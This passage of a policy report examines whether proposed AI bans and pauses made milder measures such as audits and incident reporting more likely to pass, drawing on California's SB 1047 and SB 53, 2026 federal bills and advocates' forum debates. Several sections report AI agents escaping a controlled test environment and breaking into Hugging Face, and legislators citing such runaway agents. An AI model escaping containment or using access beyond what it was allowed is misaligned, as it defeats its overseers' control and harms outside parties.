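Researchers could adapt the method to do that by sending some offices a briefing on audits and others the same briefing with a description of the ban, then comparing which legislators cosponsored an audits bill. In a similar study, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals and tested whether the information affected their support.

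### What state legislators wanted

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators' views on AI rules. Only about 2% of those invited took part. They answered in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the survey is better evidence of how legislators think about AI when it is a new issue than of what they think now.

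At that time, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 45% supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, a measure fairly close to audits, again with no clear party difference. More than half therefore did not already support risk assessments, and contrast with a ban might still have won them over.

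The parties disagreed more about how forceful regulation should be. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation and 33% softer oversight. Among Republicans, 38% preferred formal regulation, 53% softer oversight and 8% self-regulation by industry. A licensing regime would therefore have been further from the typical Republican's view than a reporting duty.

Jacobson and her co-authors also examined how several state bills became law. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a bill that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later, a group of Republicans opposed a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race, although it had no enforcement provisions. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that Republicans may have accepted the first measure partly to fend off stronger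 ones. If so, a stronger measure can help a milder one even if the milder one looks no different to legislators, because they hope that passing it will be enough to satisfy the demand for regulation.

A Republican representative in Idaho proposed requiring that courts' risk assessment tools be open to public inspection and be shown to be free of bias. He dropped the bias requirement after objections, and the legislature passed the rest unanimously. This resembles the door-in-the-face technique, since the same person made both the larger and the smaller demand. But removing the most contested part of a bill makes it easier to pass anyway, so it is unclear whether his colleagues voted for it in return for his concession.

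### From proposal to vote

Even if a proposed ban makes audits look milder to an undecided House member, several factors that survey experiments leave out can also affect her vote. Whether each one would make her more or less likely to support audits is mostly an inference from incentives.

Voters could strengthen or weaken the effect. If the ban makes audits look moderate to a legislator's constituents too, supporting audits is less risky for her in a general election. But it could still hurt her in the primary, especially if many of her primary voters want the ban and regard audits as a surrender. She has more reason to worry about the general election if her seat is competitive, and about the primary if it is safe.

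Party leaders can make her opinion irrelevant by keeping the audits bill off the floor. They can also change what she compares the bill with. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes a White House framework of March 2026 that calls for "minimally burdensome" federal rules to replace state AI laws, which Congress had twice failed to override. Such a proposal is near the opposite end of the scale from a ban, so it could cancel much of the ban's effect on how strict audits seem, as the repeal did in the range-frequency example. Leaders who oppose regulation would weaken the effect by promoting one. Leaders who wanted audits could strengthen it by letting members debate the ban first.

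Donors' reactions probably depend on how seriously they take the ban. An AI company that thinks a ban could pass has reason to support audits as the lesser burden, and its support would make it safer for legislators who rely on its money to vote for audits. A company that sees audits as the first step towards a ban has reason to finance opposition to both. Companies can also influence legislators without donating. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did as voices to listen to on AI. If companies decided to accept audits, this would probably sway Republican votes most.

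Bargaining can strengthen the effect if the ban is a credible threat. Suppose the House member dislikes all AI regulation and rates the harm from audits at 2 and from a ban at 20 (invented figures). Voting for audits is worthwhile for her if they reduce the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points, since 10% of 20 is 2. If they reduce it by only one point, she would accept a harm of 2 to avoid an expected harm of 0.2. A bill as unlikely to pass as the Sanders–Casar ban was in September 2026 therefore gives her little reason to bargain. Contrast and the compromise effect may not need a credible threat, since even an unavailable apartment shifted the choices of Simonson's students. Bargaining can also weaken the effect if supporters of the ban demand stricter provisions in return for their votes and drive away the moderate bill's original sponsors, as in the Utah case.

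Opponents whom the radical bill mobilises will probably weaken the effect. A ban threatens the whole business of a company trying to build superintelligence, so it gives that company more reason to hire lobbyists than an audit requirement would. Those lobbyists can then oppose the audits bill too. A 2021 Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI met organised opposition. According to Jacobson and colleagues, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for major changes, and it passed on a party-line vote. That bill was itself the industry's target, so it doesn't show that opposition to one bill spreads to another. If the companies spent all their effort on defeating the ban, the audits bill might even pass with less resistance.

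## What happened when AI bans and pauses stood beside milder measures?

Three times since 2023, policymakers have considered a far-reaching AI proposal and milder ones at about the same time. Governments took mild steps after a call for a six-month pause in 2023, and California enacted a mild law a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. In Congress, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law by 1 December 2026, about ten weeks after Sanders and Casar introduced their ban. Unlike the experiments, these cases involve officials deciding on actual AI rules. But nobody assigned the proposals at random, and other events could have produced each outcome.

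### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes it in support of a bill in Congress to halt the construction of AI data centres.

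No major lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models. In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain.

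At least some lawmakers openly distinguished the pause from milder action. In April 2023, Reuters reported that 12 members of the European Parliament had called for a world summit on AI. They said they disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but shared its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. Advocates of the popular version of the Overton window would hope for roughly this response. However, all 12 were already working on the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, so the letter did not convert them to regulation.

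The letter's signatories also asked for audits, liability rules and tracking of large computing facilities, so officials who took up milder ideas may have been acting on those requests. Because the signatories made all their requests at once, they did not retreat from a large demand to a small one.

Officials had many other reasons to act in 2023. ChatGPT, released the previous November, had made AI an everyday topic. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and he and hundreds of others signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The US standards agency had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January, before the letter appeared. The famous demand for a pause didn't stop governments from taking mild steps soon afterwards, but they might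 have done just as much without it.

### One state senator, two bills

California is a closer comparison because the same person proposed both bills. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

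| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write and follow one, and publish a redacted copy | Publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such rule |
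| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | For a first violation that causes harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million per violation |

The first bill allowed a $10 million penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train, so the cut in penalties was larger than it looks.

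The legislators who voted for SB 1047 hardly saw it as radical. Only the governor's veto kept it from becoming law, and even he may not have thought it was far from a bill he would sign. The case is therefore useful evidence about asking for a lot and then for less, but it provides little evidence about bans.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill held large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards. When he signed SB 53, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

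SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so the first objection in Newsom's veto of SB 1047 applies to the law he signed. But SB 53 demands less of developers. Perhaps the burden on developers had always mattered more to him than which models the law covered, or perhaps he came to accept the narrow scope once the duties were light.

### Did the first California bill prepare the second?

The evidence that a stronger proposal helped a milder one is better for Wiener's two bills than for anything else in AI policy. The door-in-the-face technique requires the same person to make both requests, and Wiener proposed the much lighter bill after Newsom vetoed his first. In his veto message, Newsom had also said he wanted some kind of safety law, which would have made rejecting the second bill awkward.

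But SB 53 began in early 2025 as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster, not as a trimmed version of SB 1047. Wiener added the transparency and reporting duties in July, after the governor's experts had recommended similar measures in June. He later removed a requirement for outside audits. The experts' report therefore explains the bill's contents at least as well as the memory of SB 1047 does.

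The experts' group itself came out of the veto, though, so SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by forcing the governor to set up a process for designing an alternative. That benefit would not require contrast or a felt duty to return a concession. It would also depend on the first bill reaching the governor's desk, because a ban that dies in committee doesn't oblige anyone to propose an alternative.

If SB 1047 had hardened opposition, SB 53 should have met more resistance than a mild bill normally would. Trade groups did oppose SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it outright and Newsom signed it. In 2024, Anthropic had said only that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks.

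Opposition may have hardened outside California. In August 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI regulation. The industry had also failed to secure a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). SB 1047 may have contributed to this mobilisation, but companies had many other concerns. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

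A similar bill failed in Utah, where no stricter one had come before it. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed". This fits the view that California needed SB 1047 first, but it is only weak evidence, because Utah's Republican senators had much more reason than California's Democratic governor to heed a letter from the Trump administration.

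The White House rejected a mild, Republican-sponsored transparency bill in Utah seven months before anyone introduced the superintelligence ban in Congress. If the White House rejects audits after the ban's introduction, that alone doesn't show that the ban turned it against them.

### Four options in Washington

By the end of September 2026, federal policymakers could choose among one very demanding bill, two milder ones and a voluntary agreement.

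| Measure | Who was behind it | What it would do | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar and other progressives | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and require approval before release | In committee in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and limit what states can require | Not passed, with Trahan rewriting it |
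| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a means of shutdown, which the government could order companies to use | In committee |
| White House accord | President Trump and six technology companies | Set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors, voluntarily | Signed on 29 September |

Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would require companies building advanced AI to get a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). It would also outlaw *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. At the press call, Casar tried to make the bill sound less drastic, saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT."

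The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower but still strict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such systems to others, they must also have earned it at least $500 million the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

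The accord is the weakest of the four because no one can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, with measures including an outside auditor and a board committee. Even so, a president who opposed mandatory rules endorsed voluntary audits six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

### The milder bills came first

The dates show that lawmakers did not turn to either of the milder bills as a more reasonable response to a proposed ban.

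| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sanders and others propose a moratorium on new AI data centres |
| 2 June | Obernolte and Trahan complete a draft that later yields the FRONTIER Act |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce the superintelligence ban |
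| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI development |
| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban in the Senate and the House |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a stricter FRONTIER Act |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of an earlier proposal, before its introduction in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, which Obernolte and Trahan had drafted by 2 June (*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group immediately complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. So the bill's drafters were hearing demands for more before there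 was a ban to compare it with.

The Republican sponsors also didn't need the ban to present their bill as moderate. In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Obernolte as saying that regulation should keep pace "without undermining American innovation", and Scott Franklin of Florida as stressing that the bill concerned only a handful of companies.

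The ban could still have affected how other members received the bills, but it is hard to tell when that effect would have started. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and dates his announcement to 3 September. A House member who follows the news had known about it for nearly three weeks when the bill appeared on 23 September. She may also have remembered the data-centre moratorium in March, or the statement in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. If the first extreme proposal has most of the effect, as the survey experiments hint, comparing her views before and after the bill appeared would miss much of it.

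### Did the milder bills gain support?

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed five on 9 September. By 18 November the bill had 11 from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

Six more cosponsors in ten weeks is a small gain. Obernolte and the cosponsors made up 12 of 435 House members, or less than 3%. Those weeks also included the announcement's aftermath, the executives' calls for a slowdown, the introduction of the ban and the election. One would expect a bipartisan bill on a subject in the headlines to pick up a few cosponsors whether or not the ban helped.

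Interest in AI oversight was rising before the ban bill of 23 September and kept rising afterwards. Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports. The Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, was already revising his own AI safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz. In November, Moran and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which soon had more than two dozen members. A group of business leaders also called for mandatory incident reporting that month.

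Floor votes would have been more revealing, but the House never voted on any of these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Members then left for a break that lasted until after the election, so those who warmed to audits or turned against them in late September had no chance to vote on them.

The best-known Republican supporters did not abandon their own bills. Obernolte was still trying to pass AI legislation in late November, and Moran was helping to lead the new caucus. If the ban had made it politically damaging for Republicans to support any AI safety bill, these two should have been among the first to feel the pressure. But both had committed themselves publicly in July, so they are poor guides to how an undecided Republican reacted.

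### What did lawmakers compare the bills with?

A ban can make audits look mild only if policymakers compare the two. News reports encouraged that comparison. Scripps News, for example, described the ban, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act in one article. But the sponsors of the milder bills compared them with other things.

Trahan compared the FRONTIER Act with voluntary promises, telling CNN, "The Frontier Act is simple, it doesn't work on the voluntary system." Scripps News ran the remark alongside its coverage of the ban. She was presenting her bill as the tough option, whereas a politician who wanted to benefit from the contrast with Sanders would have presented it as the moderate one.

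In November, Lieu asked the industry whether it wanted the federal government to regulate AI or "50 states to do it". The comparison with state law may influence companies more than the ban does, because states do pass AI laws. The ten House members who wrote to their leaders cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, so they were comparing action with the danger of inaction.

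The Alliance for Secure AI discussed the ban and milder action together, but it is an advocacy group, not a policymaker. On this thin evidence, lawmakers did not compare their bills to the ban when they explained them. They may still have made the comparison in private, and a Republican has little to gain from mentioning Sanders.

The accord gave policymakers an option weaker than mandatory audits, just as the ban gave them a much stronger one. Under range-frequency theory, that should offset some of the ban's effect. A member who prefers to do little can also now say that the companies have already agreed to bring in auditors. But by agreeing, the companies conceded that outside auditing is a reasonable request, which helps anyone who wants to make it compulsory.

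### Did the ban leave its mark on the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act became stricter after 23 September, the clearest change to a moderate measure in that period. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, whereas the original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement.

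Sanders and Casar proposed banning recursive self-improvement, among other things, and two months later the audits bill included a milder regulation of it. Their proposal may have led Trahan to add the subject. But AI companies had also been publicising how much of their research their models now did, and Democrats such as Ro Khanna and Abdul El-Sayed were working on proposals about recursive self-improvement too. Khanna cosponsored the ban and El-Sayed built on it, so their interest is not independent of it.

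Whatever prompted the changes, they may lose the bill Republican votes. Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. The bill could therefore lose the bipartisan sponsorship it began with, much as the Utah wilderness bill lost its Republican author because of stricter amendments.

Numbers are easier to trace than ideas. Several figures in the 2026 bills match those in California's two bills.

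| Figure | In California | In later bills |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | SB 1047 and SB 53 | Utah's HB 286, FRONTIER Act |
| $100 million training cost | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
| $500 million in revenue | SB 53 | Utah's HB 286, AI Kill Switch Act |
| 15 days to report an incident | SB 53 | Utah's HB 286, AI Kill Switch Act |

The threshold of 10²⁶ is older still, since Biden's order used it in 2023. Psychological anchoring may have little to do with this, because legislative staff often borrow from existing bills and companies find it easier to comply with rules that use the same cut-offs. But the AI Kill Switch Act includes both the $100 million figure and the shutdown requirement from a bill that never became law. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a bill that contained a kill switch requirement, Newsom ordered state agencies to study new safety rules, including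 whether to require a kill switch.

So a failed bill can supply the details of a later one. It is not yet clear whether the superintelligence ban will do so, because Trahan had published only an outline of her rewrite by the end of November. If her full text lowers the FRONTIER Act's threshold to the ban's 10²⁵ operations, the ban may be one reason, and the EU's AI Act, which uses the same number, may be another.

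### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later. That is much closer in time than anything involving the ban. The lawmakers who asked for faster action in September also cited runaway agents, and Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the breach when they announced their Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September.

The breach explains the timing of the milder bills better than their contents. The FRONTIER Act's provisions come from a draft that was seven weeks old when the news broke. The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the act covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test using an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran may have had much of the text ready and used the breach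 as an opportunity to introduce it.

Politicians also don't always state their real reasons. They can easily cite a break-in by AI agents in a letter to Republican leaders, but they can't easily write that Bernie Sanders's bill made this one look sensible. Even without these statements, the breach would be a strong candidate explanation, because it gave legislators new information about what AI systems could do, while the proposed ban gave them only another opinion about what to do.

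### The executives' calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, after the ban was announced but before it was introduced. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay. On 23 September, hours after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that their companies were willing to slow down. Both asked for common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents.

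Anyone who read the news the next morning could learn about a proposed ban and about two AI companies asking for milder rules. If a legislator became more open to incident reporting that week, the companies' support is a simpler explanation than the proposed ban. She could see from their support that the regulated industry could tolerate the rule, and it came from people with obvious expertise who stood to lose money.

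The executives may also have made the ban itself seem less radical. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* argues that developers lend Sanders credibility when they consider slowing themselves down. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed his bill. A more credible ban should persuade more people, but if it seems closer to the mainstream, it does less to make audits look mild by comparison. The effects of the two events therefore can't simply be added together or subtracted from each other.

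The proposed bans and pauses don't seem to have changed Trump's stated position. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax on 14 September, and on 22 September he told the United Nations that he wouldn't stifle AI's growth. A week later he signed the accord. It is hard to credit the ban with his signing, since the companies that signed had been asking for safeguards for weeks. The accord was also close to Trump's approach in June, when he ordered a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government.

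### The election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) says the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* adds the war with Iran. But in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

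The election result can explain most of what happened to the FRONTIER Act in November. In September, Trahan needed Republican votes in the House. From January she won't, so she can write the bill she wants. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, was drafting his own testing and auditing bill. All of this could have happened because the election changed who gets to decide, without anyone changing their view of audits.

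Republicans had the opposite incentive. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's summer AI bill before the new Congress convened on 3 January (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). This looks like bargaining under the now credible threat of a stricter bill from a Democratic House, rather than the threat of the superintelligence ban, which was still a long way from becoming law.

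Overriding Trump's veto takes two-thirds of those voting, which is 290 members if the whole House votes and 67 if the whole Senate does. Democrats are at least 11 votes short in the Senate and 31 short in the House, based on the House seats decided by 1 December. Both audits and the ban, which Sanders intends to reintroduce in January, will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

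## What do AI safety advocates disagree about, and which claims does the evidence support?

AI safety advocates have argued for years about whether to ask for the policies they want or the ones lawmakers seem ready to accept. Much of the argument has taken place on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and participants mostly rely on their own dealings with officials rather than on studies. Many of their claims are empirical, so the research on radical proposals is relevant, although almost none of it involved legislators or AI. Whether advocates should say what they believe regardless of the effect is an ethical question that experiments can't answer.

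### Small wins

Trevor Levin, who has worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI safety advocates rely too much on the idea of the Overton window. In April 2024, in the thread *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), he wrote that effective people in Washington more often look for small wins that do some good by themselves and move policy closer to what they ultimately want. He also thinks such wins are hard to reverse. His example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which he expected to leave the government with an office that had the authority and experience to monitor advanced AI. A later government could then expand that office instead of creating one.

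Research has found that politicians cling to whatever policy they regard as the status quo. This supports his view, since a small win becomes the status quo once it passes. But President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. An executive order is also much easier to undo than a law, so the revocation is weak evidence of how long a law on audits would last.

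It is less clear that a small win makes the next step easier. Illinois Republicans may have accepted a mild AI rule in 2019 partly to fend off stronger ones, in which case a small win can also satisfy the demand for regulation. Nobody seems to have compared states that passed a mild AI law with similar states that didn't, to see which later passed a stricter one.

Someone with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes few bills and that those tend to be large. But many small proposals become law as part of a large bill, which weakens the objection. Others named successful groups that take a hard line, while Levin named the farm lobby, which has quietly kept subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars a year. He had asked for systematic studies because anyone can find examples for either side.

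The choice also depends on how much time is left. Suppose, with invented figures, that demanding a ban now has a 2% chance of producing one. Advocates could instead try to pass two smaller laws first, each with a 50% chance, and if both passed, a ban would have a 16% chance. If advocates have time to finish before someone builds superintelligence, this route has a 4% chance of producing a ban (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16). It is the better route to a ban if the chance of having enough time is above 50%. Levin agreed that a long shot makes sense if there is no time to build on small wins, but he preferred small steps even with only five years left.

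### Do radical proposals discredit their authors?

Levin also argued that a radical proposal can make its author and their allies look unreasonable. Busy policymakers quickly judge ideas by whether credible people agree on them, so they may dismiss a whole group because of one strange idea. He and others call this "poisoning the well."

Levin's main example was a 2023 *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people mention bombing data centres as the extreme position. This sometimes seemed to make a milder idea sound reasonable (contrast) and sometimes seemed to give people a reason to ignore everyone who worried about AI (assimilation), but nobody counted which was more common.

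Another participant in the discussion had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings with advocates. None complained that ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why their proposal was stuck. This participant concluded that advocates lose credibility by being uninformed, rude or unclear about what they want. Levin replied that a more radical request is harder to explain well and usually involves more complicated procedures. For example, creating an agency to license AI training is more complicated than amending an export law, which is fairly simple.

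These conversations are unusual because they involved actual policymakers. But the question was what annoyed them, not whether a radical proposal had changed their view of a milder one, and the conversations may have missed officials who had written off a group and refused to meet it. Experiments on the public have had mixed results. Germans became less supportive of a climate policy when they learned that a party they considered radical backed it, which fits Levin's view. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, however, radical demands did not reduce support for a moderate group, which fits the view of Levin's critics. The evidence lacks an experiment that shows legislators a proposed ban and then measures their support for a specific AI bill.

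Tyler Johnston, also replying to Levin, cited anchoring and the radical flank research as reasons to think radical proposals help. Both findings are real, but anchoring works best with numbers, and a ban doesn't include any. The gains in the radical flank research were small and came mainly from radical tactics.

Johnston's other argument was about *preference falsification*, professing in public a view one doesn't hold. Suppose ten legislators privately favour licensing but none wants to be the first to say so. One will speak once a single colleague has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to ten. If Sanders speaks up, all ten follow. But if the legislator who was waiting for two speakers holds out for three, only one follows. A radical proposal could therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on how many colleagues each legislator is waiting for, which nobody can observe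 in advance. An anonymous survey could at least show how many legislators hide their views on AI.

### Should advocates state the danger plainly?

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that advocates who believe AI could kill everyone should say so without embarrassment, because listeners pick up on shame and treat the idea as shameful too.

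Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a far greater worry, and that this could start within three years.

His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly. This difference between private and public praise is some evidence of the preference falsification that Johnston suspected.

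Soares has shown that some influential people are more receptive than his colleagues expected, but not that blunt speech works better than cautious speech, since nobody made the cautious case to a comparable group. The official at the dinner was already worried, and someone's praise for a book doesn't show that they would vote for a bill.

Warnings of catastrophe did not convince conservatives in Engagious's message tests. This is some evidence against his view, although the warnings came from technology executives rather than from an advocate speaking from conviction. Researchers could give legislators' offices the same audit proposal with either a blunt or a cautious account of the danger, and compare how many members support each version.

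Gabriel Alfour, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies against superintelligence, thinks caution solves the wrong problem. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he writes that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk or of what preventing superintelligence would take. A policymaker who hasn't may have no settled view of a ban, so it could fall in her latitude of non-commitment, but she could also reject it the first time she hears of it. Fewer members of Congress were probably unaware of the subject after the events of September 2026.

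Levin and Soares disagree less than they seem to. Levin praised the 2023 statement comparing extinction risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and distinguished it from demanding that particular governments take radical action. Soares, in a footnote to *A case for courage*, suggests telling a senator plainly what one believes and then working with the senator wherever their interests overlap. An advocate could follow both by telling a House member that AI may cause human extinction and asking her to vote for audits. Most research on radical flanks concerns groups' demands and tactics rather than how serious they say the problem is, so it doesn't test this combination.

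### Can a mild bill make the danger look small?

Soares objects to that combination, though. He thinks that when people warn that AI is about to kill everyone but propose annual reports, listeners suspect they don't really believe the warning. In the comments on *A case for courage*, he adds that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, implied that annual safety reports could deal with the problem fairly well.

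Soares had advised the bill's drafters to name the threat of extinction and write a bill that addressed it. After the veto, a friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that this advice was wrong, because even the actual bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the bill had not been clear enough. He pointed out that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had discussed AI regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for large companies, not survival. He admits that the veto fits both readings.

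Later events support the friend's view of what could pass. Three months after the essay appeared, Newsom signed the much milder SB 53. One critic in the comments also thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, and Soares did not really dispute this. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he warned that hindsight might have distorted his memory.

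SB 1047 is also a poor example of a bill that made the danger look small, because it required much more than reports, including outside audits and a means of shutting models down. People may well infer something about a problem from the proposed remedy, as they may have inferred what a normal fine was from the fines proposed. A better test would describe the same danger to everyone, propose a reporting duty to some and a ban to others, and ask how serious the danger seems. Nobody appears to have run this test for AI.

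In the same comments, someone from the campaign group PauseAI described expecting people who joined over lesser concerns to start worrying about extinction risk later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But PauseAI got no response when it shared its material in a Facebook group of some 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, and campaigns on copyright attracted little attention. This suggests that a milder message doesn't automatically reach more people. However, recruiting activists is different from persuading legislators, and the commenter didn't say how an extinction message fared in the same group.

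### Can a moderate position make a radical one look worse?

In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Lermen argues that if, as is usually argued, a radical position can make a moderate one look sensible, then a new moderate position can make an existing one look radical. He imagines explorers in a cave that is starting to collapse. Some want to go deeper and others want to leave. Then a third group proposes going deeper with helmets on. When a large rock falls, the explorers put on helmets instead of turning back.

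The story is an analogy without data, but range-frequency theory offers a way to check its reasoning. Suppose a policymaker is comparing no new law (strictness 0), licensing (6) and a ban (10). Licensing has a range score of 0.60 and a frequency score of 0.50, so its judged strictness is the average of the two, 0.55. If someone then proposes audits at 4, licensing is stricter than two of the three other options instead of one of two, which raises its frequency score to 0.67 and its judged strictness to 0.63. The ban stays at 1.00 because it is still the strictest option.

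On this theory, Lermen's effect should reduce support for licensing, but it can't make the ban look more extreme. The ban could still lose support through the compromise effect, since some policymakers who would have chosen it over no law may prefer a new middle option. Simonson's experiments with calculators and apartments make that plausible. However, Simonovits's policy experiments added extreme options to moderate ones. An experiment that instead added audits to a choice between a ban and no law would test Lermen's claim directly.

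If he is right, groups that want audits and groups that want a ban have conflicting interests, because each can gain from the other's presence while making the other's goal harder to reach.

### Do people forget what used to be radical?

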